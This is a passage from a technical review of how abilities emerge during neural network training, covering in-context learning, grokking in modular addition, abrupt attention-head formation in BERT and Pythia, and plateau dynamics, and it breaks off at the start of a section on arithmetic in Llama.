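If every emergent ability depended on in-context learning, a single mechanism might explain the whole list that Wei and colleagues compiled. Lu and colleagues (2023) tested part of this idea on 22 tasks with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Berti and colleagues report that the models did only slightly better than chance when the prompt contained no worked examples. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models' emergent abilities depended on in-context learning, and that training them to follow instructions had not given them a separate ability to reason.

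This is good evidence that examples in the prompt mattered for models of that generation. It doesn't show that induction heads are the reason, since Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning depends mainly on other heads. Berti and colleagues doubt that the result applies to newer models, citing those models' high scores in mathematics, coding and science. High scores alone don't identify the mechanism, though, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with and without examples on the newer models.

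### In-context learning can fade

A circuit that forms suddenly may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on labelled characters. The models could either find a matching character in the context and copy its label, or memorize the label of each class, which stayed the same throughout training. To see which method a model used, the researchers tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying from the context works.

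Accuracy on that test rose and then fell as training continued, while the models slowly became better at recalling labels from memory. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that the ability was disappearing. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas Singh, Chan and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

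More classes and wider models slowed the decline, which suggests that in-context learning and memorization compete for space in the network. Deeper models did not consistently slow it. A moderate penalty on large weights kept in-context learning intact for as long as the researchers trained the models. They call the fading the opposite of grokking because memorization replaces the more general method. If so, further training does not always consolidate a general rule.

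*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) complicates this account. According to Berti and colleagues, the smaller models in that study ended up with a hybrid of the two methods, using memory to pick out the right label from those in the context. The models kept using the induction heads in the second layer, but the heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. In-context learning persisted when the researchers made the matching character in the context identical to the one in the question.

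None of these experiments used a large language model. Singh, Chan and colleagues found that the fading is delayed by two properties of natural text: it has a huge number of different words, and most of them are rare. A related loss occurred when Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on text in another language such as Basque. Berti and colleagues report that in-context learning collapsed almost completely within 2,000 steps if the new data contained no English, but that including 20% English preserved more than 94% of it. Both versions ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well, yet their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. An abrupt change of data caused this loss, so the experiment doesn't show that longer training on the same data would have the same effect.

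### A jump in training time, not in scale

Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined. They formed within the first 1% or 2% of training in the large models, and with plenty of training left in the small ones. Above one layer, the finished models' in-context learning scores therefore hardly varied with size. The score was about 0.4 in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

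Large models may still use context better than small ones, despite the flat score. They predict every token better, and they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage, which a comparison between tokens 50 and 500 leaves out. Reducing the loss by another 0.4 is probably also harder for a model whose loss is already low. Large models may therefore have further mechanisms that small ones lack, but the formation of induction heads can't explain a jump between GPT-3 models of 13 and 175 billion parameters.

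A more abstract relative of the induction head is a better candidate for an ability that jumps as models get larger. Berti and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues (2025) on models that have to recognize patterns such as ABA and ABB in unfamiliar tokens. Early heads convert the tokens into abstract symbols, later ones continue the pattern of symbols, and others turn the predicted symbol back into a token. The heads that continue the pattern largely overlap with the function-vector heads, and most are not ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues found this circuit in three model families with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters did poorly on the task and had no robust version of the first step. GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

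## Modular addition, where the algorithm forms before the test score rises

The parts of an induction circuit improve for a while before the loss drops. This early progress is much more pronounced in small networks that learn modular addition, which build a general algorithm over thousands of training steps while still getting most unseen sums wrong. Researchers understand the algorithm well enough to measure its growth, so this is the clearest case of a real mechanism forming gradually before a sudden rise in test score. It is also the clearest case of a general algorithm replacing a cruder solution. But these networks learned a single closed task from a small set of examples, each seen thousands of times, under constant pressure to keep their weights small. The evidence for anything similar in language-model pretraining is still weak.

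### Grokking and abrupt learning

A network groks a task when its accuracy on unseen examples rises long after it has reached perfect accuracy on the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers that filled in the gaps in tables of calculations. Many of these tables used modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division. On a clock, for example, five hours after 9 is 2. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, which had to learn from the table alone that 5 comes after 4.

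In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the possible problems in division modulo 97. It answered those almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to answer those almost perfectly.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on about 25% to 30% of the table and found that each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. Networks trained on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 never grokked and only memorized their training examples, even with 95% of the table.

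In grokking, performance on unseen examples jumps after the training loss is already low, whereas in abrupt learning, such as the formation of induction heads, the training loss also drops suddenly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that the amount of data can determine which occurs. They trained two-layer transformers to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. With fresh sequences at every step, the training and test losses dropped suddenly and together as induction heads formed. With only 512 sequences to reuse, the network fitted those first and generalized later. They found the same contrast in five-digit addition when they cut the training set to 700 sums.

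### Adding with angles

For their main experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They used the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs at every training step and tested the network on the rest. They then worked out from its weights how it adds.

The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and checks which answer fits the result. A number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle for several frequencies.

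A smaller case, 5 + 4 modulo 7, shows the steps. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a full turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees. The network combines them with a standard identity:

$$\cos(A + B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

With these angles, that is $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22$, the cosine of 102.9 degrees, which is the angle for 2. The angles add up to more than a full turn, but removing a full turn doesn't change the cosine, so the network gets the remainder without dividing. A similar identity gives the sine.

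The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a + b - c))$, which equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for all others. It adds the scores across frequencies:

| Possible answer | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

At frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answer. Using both frequencies increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. Modulo 113, a single wave would separate the answers much less clearly. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

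Several measurements support this account. A weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Of its 512 MLP neurons, 433 each closely follow a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose considerably. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Four more networks trained with different random seeds used the same method with other frequencies.

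### Growth behind a flat test score

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly as a mechanism forms, before the behaviour it supports changes. Nanda and colleagues built two by repeating their ablations at checkpoints throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the logits, which shows how well the wave method would do on its own. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums, which shows how well the network would do using what it had memorized instead.

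The two measures divide the training run into three phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, the training loss stays low and flat, but the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network answers the training sums less and less from memory. The restricted loss falls, which shows that the wave method is getting better. Test performance stays poor because the memorized solution still interferes on unseen sums. The test score jumps only during cleanup, when the network discards that solution. In all five runs, memorization ended at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different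 times.

This case doesn't fit either reading of emergence neatly. Test loss also improved suddenly, even though it is a continuous score, which contradicts the metric reading. Researchers could see the earlier progress only by removing part of the network's output, which they could do because they knew the algorithm. The simplest version of the circuit reading doesn't fit either, because the circuit had formed well before the sudden improvement, which happened when training removed the circuit's competitor.

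Neither measure could have predicted the jump, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network and looked back at earlier checkpoints. They say they have no general way to tell when such a transition will occur. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede new abilities is retrospective in this way.

### Why the general circuit wins

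After memorization, the network already answers every training sum correctly, so it is not obvious why training should change anything. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. The network minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

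Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the model's answers are correct, larger logits give them higher probability and so reduce the prediction loss, but larger logits require larger weights. A circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even if both answer every training example correctly.

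Memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example must be stored separately, while a general algorithm already covers it. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, the general circuit always needs 200 units of squared norm, while memorization needs 0.2 units per example. Memorization is then more efficient with 500 examples, when it needs 100 units, but less efficient with 3,800, when it needs 760. The two are equally efficient at 1,000 examples, and Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

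They tested this on addition modulo 113. To get networks that could only memorize, they gave the training sums random answers. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned the general algorithm did not.

The account also led them to predict a reversal, which they named ungrokking. They trained a network on all the sums until it got every one right, then continued training it on only a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. Accuracy depended sharply on the size of the subset and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts.

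Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and some networks might stop halfway. At least six of 200 runs clearly ended at middling accuracy, including one that reached 83%. These runs are weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, because the theory implied only that such runs were possible.

To produce a delay, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Otherwise, the network would use it from the beginning. Varma and colleagues built a toy model in which each circuit's strength is the product of two learned numbers, much like the toy model of induction heads, so low starting values make a circuit slow to develop. The model grokked when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn, but when both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

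It is unclear why real networks learn the general circuit more slowly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* does not explain this, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still calls the length of the delay a fundamental unresolved question before offering its own theory.

The larger gap in the account is that grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularization (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions), but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent slightly favors efficient circuits even without weight decay. That would explain why grokking is slower and harder to produce without it, but they did not test this idea.

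### How far this counts as consolidation

The modular addition network replaced a table of memorized answers with one procedure, and researchers can identify the procedure and show that the network depends on it. Few claims of consolidation have evidence this direct. But a memorized answer differs from a heuristic, because a heuristic works on some unseen inputs and the memorized table gives wrong answers on nearly all of them.

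Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp transition relies on this difference. They assume there are only two groups of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, with none in between. In realistic settings they expect many families of circuits, with widely varying speeds and efficiencies. Heuristics would be among the intermediate circuits. If each intermediate circuit is somewhat more general and efficient than the last, a network could move through them gradually, or settle on a set of heuristics that is efficient enough.

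The experiment is also a limited test of generality, because the unseen sums use the same 113 numbers as the training sums. It includes nothing comparable to adding longer numbers than those seen in training. Within that range, the network answers almost perfectly. Among the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, all those that generalized used some version of the same algorithm.

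Grokking also occurs only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 10% or 20% of the sums modulo 113, the networks had not generalized after 40,000 steps. Networks trained on 30% to 50% of the sums grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately, because memorizing so many sums offered no advantage even at the start. Modulo 53, where there are fewer sums to memorize, the network generalized only after the researchers increased weight decay fivefold.

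*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Barez and colleagues describe the size of the starting weights as the controlling factor. Varma and colleagues think large starting weights let a network memorize quickly, while weight decay takes a long time to shrink them. Much of the delay can therefore depend more on the training setup than on the task.

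A late rise in the test score does not prove that a circuit has formed. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between examples. Neither has attention heads or layers that could form a circuit. The evidence for a circuit in modular addition comes from analysis of the weights and from ablations, and a claim that a late rise in a language model's test score reflects a new circuit would need similar evidence.

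Ungrokking shows that a network can lose a general algorithm if its training data no longer favours it. Varma and colleagues suspect that efficiency also explains why in-context learning faded in models trained on labelled characters, and why weight decay preserved it.

### Delayed generalization in pretraining

Language models usually train on most of their text about once, whereas the modular addition network had trained on each sum in its training set more than 9,000 times by the time its test loss dropped. When Nanda and colleagues gave a network fresh five-digit sums at every step, it did not grok, because it had no fixed set of examples to memorize. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers grokking relevant to language models because pretraining might become more like the grokking setup if developers run short of new text and repeat what they have.

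The definition of grokking is hard to apply when training data isn't repeated, because pretraining has no separate set of training questions for each ability. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) describes learning to copy from the context as a special kind of grokking, but it covers only that task. Under the narrower definition used here, the formation of induction heads is abrupt learning rather than grokking.

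Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delays between memorization and improved test accuracy in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stable. They matched groups of memorized texts with similar questions from tests of mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model had memorized later.

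This is less impressive because Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so accuracy in each group was bound to rise around that checkpoint. They also acknowledge that the loss on a text can already be low before the model trains on it. The low loss then reflects generalization from other text, so the delay that follows is not a delay between memorizing and generalizing.

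Li and colleagues also studied routing inside OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a few of the many small subnetworks in each layer. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes of different texts through the model became more alike. The average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. But these figures come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training would correlate strongly. Nobody has shown that the shared routes carry out a general algorithm, or that accuracy depends on them.

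*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled study of the question. The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They called a pair exposed if its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

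For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before unexposed pairs. A sixth pattern that met the criteria for the test showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis. For most patterns, the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities grew over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not an artifact of the 80% threshold. The overall training loss fell smoothly and did not indicate when the models would learn each pattern.

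The delay might have a simpler cause than a switch from memorization to a rule. Phrases that appear in web text probably use more familiar vocabulary, and a model learns common words sooner. Muckatira and colleagues did not get the same delays when they divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, but this doesn't rule out word frequency, because random groups have the same mix of common and rare words. An exposed phrase could also first appear late in the 2,000 steps, after the model had already learned the pattern.

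Muckatira and colleagues found that as accuracy on unexposed pairs rose, a few attention heads attended more to the word that determines the correct form, such as "this" in the example. The shift suggests that the ability may depend on these heads, but they did not disable the heads to check.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar order of events in experiments by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) on how models learn facts. Attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance plateaued, and performance then improved rapidly. Unlike the algorithm for modular addition, however, a circuit for retrieving stored facts need not replace memorization with a general rule.

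## Attention patterns that form abruptly in BERT and Pythia

Attention patterns provide better evidence than grokking that mechanisms change suddenly during ordinary language-model training. In BERT and small Pythia models, some abilities appear at about the time a few attention heads start attending to the right words. Researchers have also altered these abilities by intervening on attention, so the two don't merely coincide. But the models are small, the tasks are simple, and the saved checkpoints are often too far apart to show whether the attention patterns form suddenly.

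### Heads that follow grammar

BERT, an older Google model, learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch with three random seeds to find out when such heads form and whether grammatical ability depends on them.

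To compute an attachment score, they picked the head that best tracked each type of relation, then counted how often a word's strongest attention link in that head led to the word it grammatically depends on. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, the set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that Muckatira and colleagues also used.

The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began to climb steeply soon afterwards. Both jumps also appeared in continuous scores (the attention weight on grammatical neighbours and the relative probability of the correct sentence), so the choice of metric can't explain them.

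At BERT's batch size, the drop in loss occurs between roughly 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens, within the range where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The overlap is probably a coincidence. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the timing also depends on the number of weight updates. In their small GPT-2 models, grammatical heads and induction heads formed at around 64 million tokens.

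### Changing the pattern during training

Chen and colleagues then added a term to BERT's training loss that discourages or encourages attention between grammatically related words:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{\text{related pairs}} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between words $x_i$ and $x_j$ in any head, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

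| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the pattern suppressed throughout, neither the attachment score nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump. This is much better evidence than the order of events, because changing the attention pattern also changed the ability. However, guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so suppression removed only about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. BERT must have other ways to get many of these sentences right. The penalty could also have disrupted something else, since grammatically related words are often adjacent. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause might be a structure closely associated with the one they measured.

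Promoting grammatical attention throughout training did not improve the model's grammar. BLiMP accuracy stayed at 74%, and the prediction loss became much worse. Across 25 public BERT runs, the attachment score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the model needs some of this structure but does not benefit from more.

When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress the pattern, the loss dropped separately and earlier, at around step 6,000. They suspect that the model was learning to use the content of distant words instead of nearby grammar. If they lifted the penalty before this drop, grammatical attention still appeared suddenly, and sooner than usual, but if they lifted it well afterwards, there was never a sudden rise. Models did worst when the penalty ended in the middle of the drop. An early strategy can therefore keep a later one from forming,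 at least for as long as these models trained, so consolidation may depend on the order in which a model learns things. The small benefit of brief suppression was no longer significant after longer training.

These effects also appear in models that predict the next token. When Aoyama and Wilcox penalized grammatical attention in two-layer GPT-2 models, the models' BLiMP scores fell. Penalizing attention that copies from repeated sequences almost eliminated induction heads and weakened in-context learning.

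In Muckatira and colleagues' models, the heads whose attention changed most differed from one grammatical pattern to another. This looks more like a set of specialized parts than a single mechanism for grammar.

### Single prompts in Pythia

BLiMP accuracy is an average over 67,000 sentence pairs, so it could hide sharper changes on individual pairs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) followed single prompts through the Pythia training runs that van der Wal and colleagues had compared. There were ten runs for each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters.

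One prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. Another tested whether the model would complete a repeated word. In the third, the model had to continue a numbered list. This skill also features in the quantization model, a theory that explains smooth loss curves as the sum of many sudden gains. The last tested indirect object identification. For example, if Mary and John are out together and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary" as the next name. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the correct token was the most probable.

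All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to copy the string of numbers, but some of the smaller ones never did. When the models learned to do this varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article, describes one run at 410 million parameters in which the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then jumped to about 0.6. This is the continuous probability of a single token, so neither a pass mark nor compounding errors can have produced the jump.

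These results support the idea that some abilities jump with scale because only larger models make a transition before training ends. Every Pythia model trains for the same 143,000 steps, so a small model that lacks an ability at the end might have acquired it with more training or a different seed.

Baherwani and colleagues emphasize that the seeds do not isolate the effect of a model's starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that changing the seed in this set of models also changes how the training text is divided into batches. They also cite earlier work in which several kinds of circuit appeared in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, whatever the model's size. That seems to conflict with larger models learning sooner, but a circuit might exist for some time before a model uses it on a particular prompt.

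### Patching later attention into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that got a prompt right with the one before it. The researchers gave both checkpoints the same prompt. In the earlier checkpoint, they then replaced one head's attention map (the weights it gives to each position) with the map from the later one:

$$\text{patched output} = S_{\text{after}}\,V_{\text{before}}$$

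$S_{\text{after}}$ is the attention map from the later checkpoint, and $V_{\text{before}}$ is the information the head can move in the earlier one. If combining them raises the probability of the correct token, the earlier model could already use the information but was not attending to the right place.

They tested every head separately and ranked the heads by how much each patch helped. After leaving out heads that merely attended more to the first token in the prompt, a common pattern with no clear connection to the task, they patched up to 16 of the top heads together. The probability of the correct answer rose as they added heads, and the patches recovered most of the gain the model would otherwise have made by the next checkpoint. On the number-copying prompt, two heads were enough to recover most of the gain. One attended to the previous token and the other to the number the model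 had to copy, much like the two parts of an induction circuit.

We would expect this activation patching result if emergent abilities come from new circuits. It also suggests that the earlier model was missing very little. In the test with Mary and John, one head already gave substantial weight to "John" before the jump and gave most of its weight to "Mary" afterwards, so training had corrected an existing pattern in this head.

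But a patched attention map that points to "Mary" almost contains the answer, and the later model may have used several other components to work out where to point. The test therefore shows that the obstacle was finding the right place, but not which weights had to change to overcome it. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the combined gain, which probably makes the recovery larger than it would be on a new prompt.

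The same model often learned to answer different copying prompts correctly at different times. Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important heads for pairs of these prompts in seven models with 410 million parameters. The two lists shared between 2 and 10 heads, with an average of 6, whereas chance would give one or two. Most of the models therefore seem to reuse part of a common mechanism for copying, but much of each list was specific to the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model might learn the copying procedure all at once and learn when to apply it more gradually, though testing a single prompt can't distinguish a general procedure from a narrower rule.

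### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks with known correct attention patterns, because natural text has no single correct pattern to compare a model with. In the first, a model reads 16 random binary digits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new digit depends on a fixed set of three input digits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The correct attention pattern for each new digit covers only those three input positions.

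A one-layer transformer learned the outputs one at a time. Its total loss fell in steps, with a plateau before each. In one step the researchers examined closely, two heads went from spreading their attention widely to focusing on the right positions, just as the loss on one output dropped to zero.

The choice of task helps explain the plateaus. If a model knows only two of the three relevant digits, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so finding some of the positions doesn't improve its predictions. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Difficulty in the experiments roughly followed these numbers. With 16 digits, the task was hardest when each output depended on about half of them. With 32, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just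 one digit or on all of them. Language is probably easier to learn in this respect, because attending to some of the relevant words usually improves a prediction a little.

The second task varied the length of the text while keeping the pattern simple. The model read successive rows of coloured cells, in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above, and had to infer the rule from the earlier rows. Longer rows lengthened the plateau. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rules were no more complicated. Longer rows also meant fewer examples per batch, because the researchers fixed the number of tokens in each batch, and this may explain some of the difficulty.

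Baherwani and colleagues nearly eliminated the plateau on both tasks by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions throughout training. With its attention on those positions, the model learned the remaining calculation easily. On the task with rows of cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. On a version of the digit task where the model had barely improved in 10,000 steps without the bonus, it finished learning in under 1,000.

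On the digit task, a model with 128 very small attention heads also learned faster than one of the same total width with fewer, larger heads. The researchers think each head can learn the pattern independently, so a larger model has more chances to learn it. Edelman and colleagues explained the advantage of wide networks similarly. This would explain why larger Pythia models learn sooner and more reliably, but those models also differ in depth and in the size of their internal vectors, so the Pythia results can't isolate the effect of the number of heads.

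### A feedback loop that ends the plateau

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain the plateau mathematically, using a task in which partial progress does help. A simplified model receives $T$ random $d$-dimensional vectors and must learn both to attend to the last one and to apply a fixed transformation to it.

Let $w$ measure how far the model has learned the transformation, and let $\Delta a$ be the difference between the attention score of the last vector and that of the others. Leaving out the noise from irrelevant vectors, training changes them at the rates

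$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(\sqrt{d} - \alpha w)}{d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(\sqrt{d} - \alpha w)}{d}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the last vector. At the start, attention is uniform, so $\alpha = 1/T$. With 512 vectors, the one that matters gets only 0.2% of the attention, and $w$ grows very slowly. Attention does not improve at all while $w$ is zero, because attending to the right vector is useless to a model that can't yet do anything with it. As $w$ grows, attention starts to shift towards the last vector, which speeds up the learning of $w$ in turn. The loss drops sharply once this loop gets going.

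The plateau's length is proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, so doubling the sequence length $T$ roughly doubles the plateau. In their survey, Berti and colleagues describe the dependence on sequence length as a square root, but Zucchet and colleagues found a fitted exponent of 0.99 in their simulations, which supports direct proportion.

The exponents change in more realistic models. Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers to read a list of paired symbols and recall the partner of a given symbol, a task that an induction head can solve. The plateau lengthened in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, close to the square law that Muşat and colleagues derived for a similar task. Zucchet and colleagues suspect the exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to develop together.

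Repetition shortens the plateau. In the simplified model, if the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the sequence, it starts with $B$ times as much attention and the plateau is about $B$ times shorter. In the recall task, repeating the relevant pair sped up learning by up to a factor of four. Too much repetition, however, led the transformers to learn strategies that failed on ordinary lists, such as answering with whichever partner appears most often.

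### How sudden the change is

Both the theory and experiments on small models suggest that attention improves before the loss drops. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one attention head to read 16 numbers and write the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8. It was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

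They also multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. When they supplied the finished attention pattern from the start, the rest of the network learned without a noticeable plateau. Supplying the finished MLP layer made little difference. Attention was therefore the slow part of learning this task, as in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks.

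During the plateau, the model quickly learned the first output, which it only had to copy. On four-digit addition, a similar model first learned whether the sum had a leading 1. For most other outputs, it tended to repeat one token, and its internal vectors at different positions became almost parallel. Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms very early in the training of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average similarity between these vectors (1 means they point in the same direction) fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. The shared symptoms connect the small experiments to real pretraining, but they don't show that slow attention learning was the cause there.

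If attention improves gradually in Pythia too, the available checkpoints could easily miss it. After step 512 they are as much as 1,000 steps apart, and each step uses slightly more than 2 million tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints can be about 2 billion tokens apart. Induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' small models formed over about 2.5 billion tokens, so at that spacing most of their formation would have fallen between two checkpoints and looked instantaneous. Baherwani and colleagues' results show that the probability of a correct answer can change quickly relative to the length of training, but not that the attention pattern appears all at once. Retraining from the checkpoint before a jump and saving the weights every few steps would show whether the pattern forms gradually in these models.

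It is less clear how far the results apply to other abilities. The largest model that Baherwani and colleagues patched had 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way. In the tests of copying, repetition and indirect objects, the correct answer already appears in the prompt, so the model needs to do little more than attend to the right place. In arithmetic, a model that attends to the right digits must still calculate the sum.

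## Arithmetic inside Llama and Pythia, built from many narrow rules

When a pretrained language model adds or subtracts, a few attention heads bring the numbers together and the MLP layers calculate the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that neurons in those layers follow narrow rules, such as favouring answers between 150 and 180, and that many such rules combine to produce the right answer. In Pythia, the rules accumulated gradually during training, and no general algorithm seems to have replaced them. That counts against both a sudden new circuit and consolidation, at least in this model. But Pythia was never good at these problems, and other researchers have found more orderly structure in the same models. It also isn't always clear how a large set of rules that work together differs from an algorithm.

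### From "226 − 68 =" to 158

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. No number in a prompt was above 300, and every answer was a single token. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number up to 999, so "226" is one token instead of three digits.

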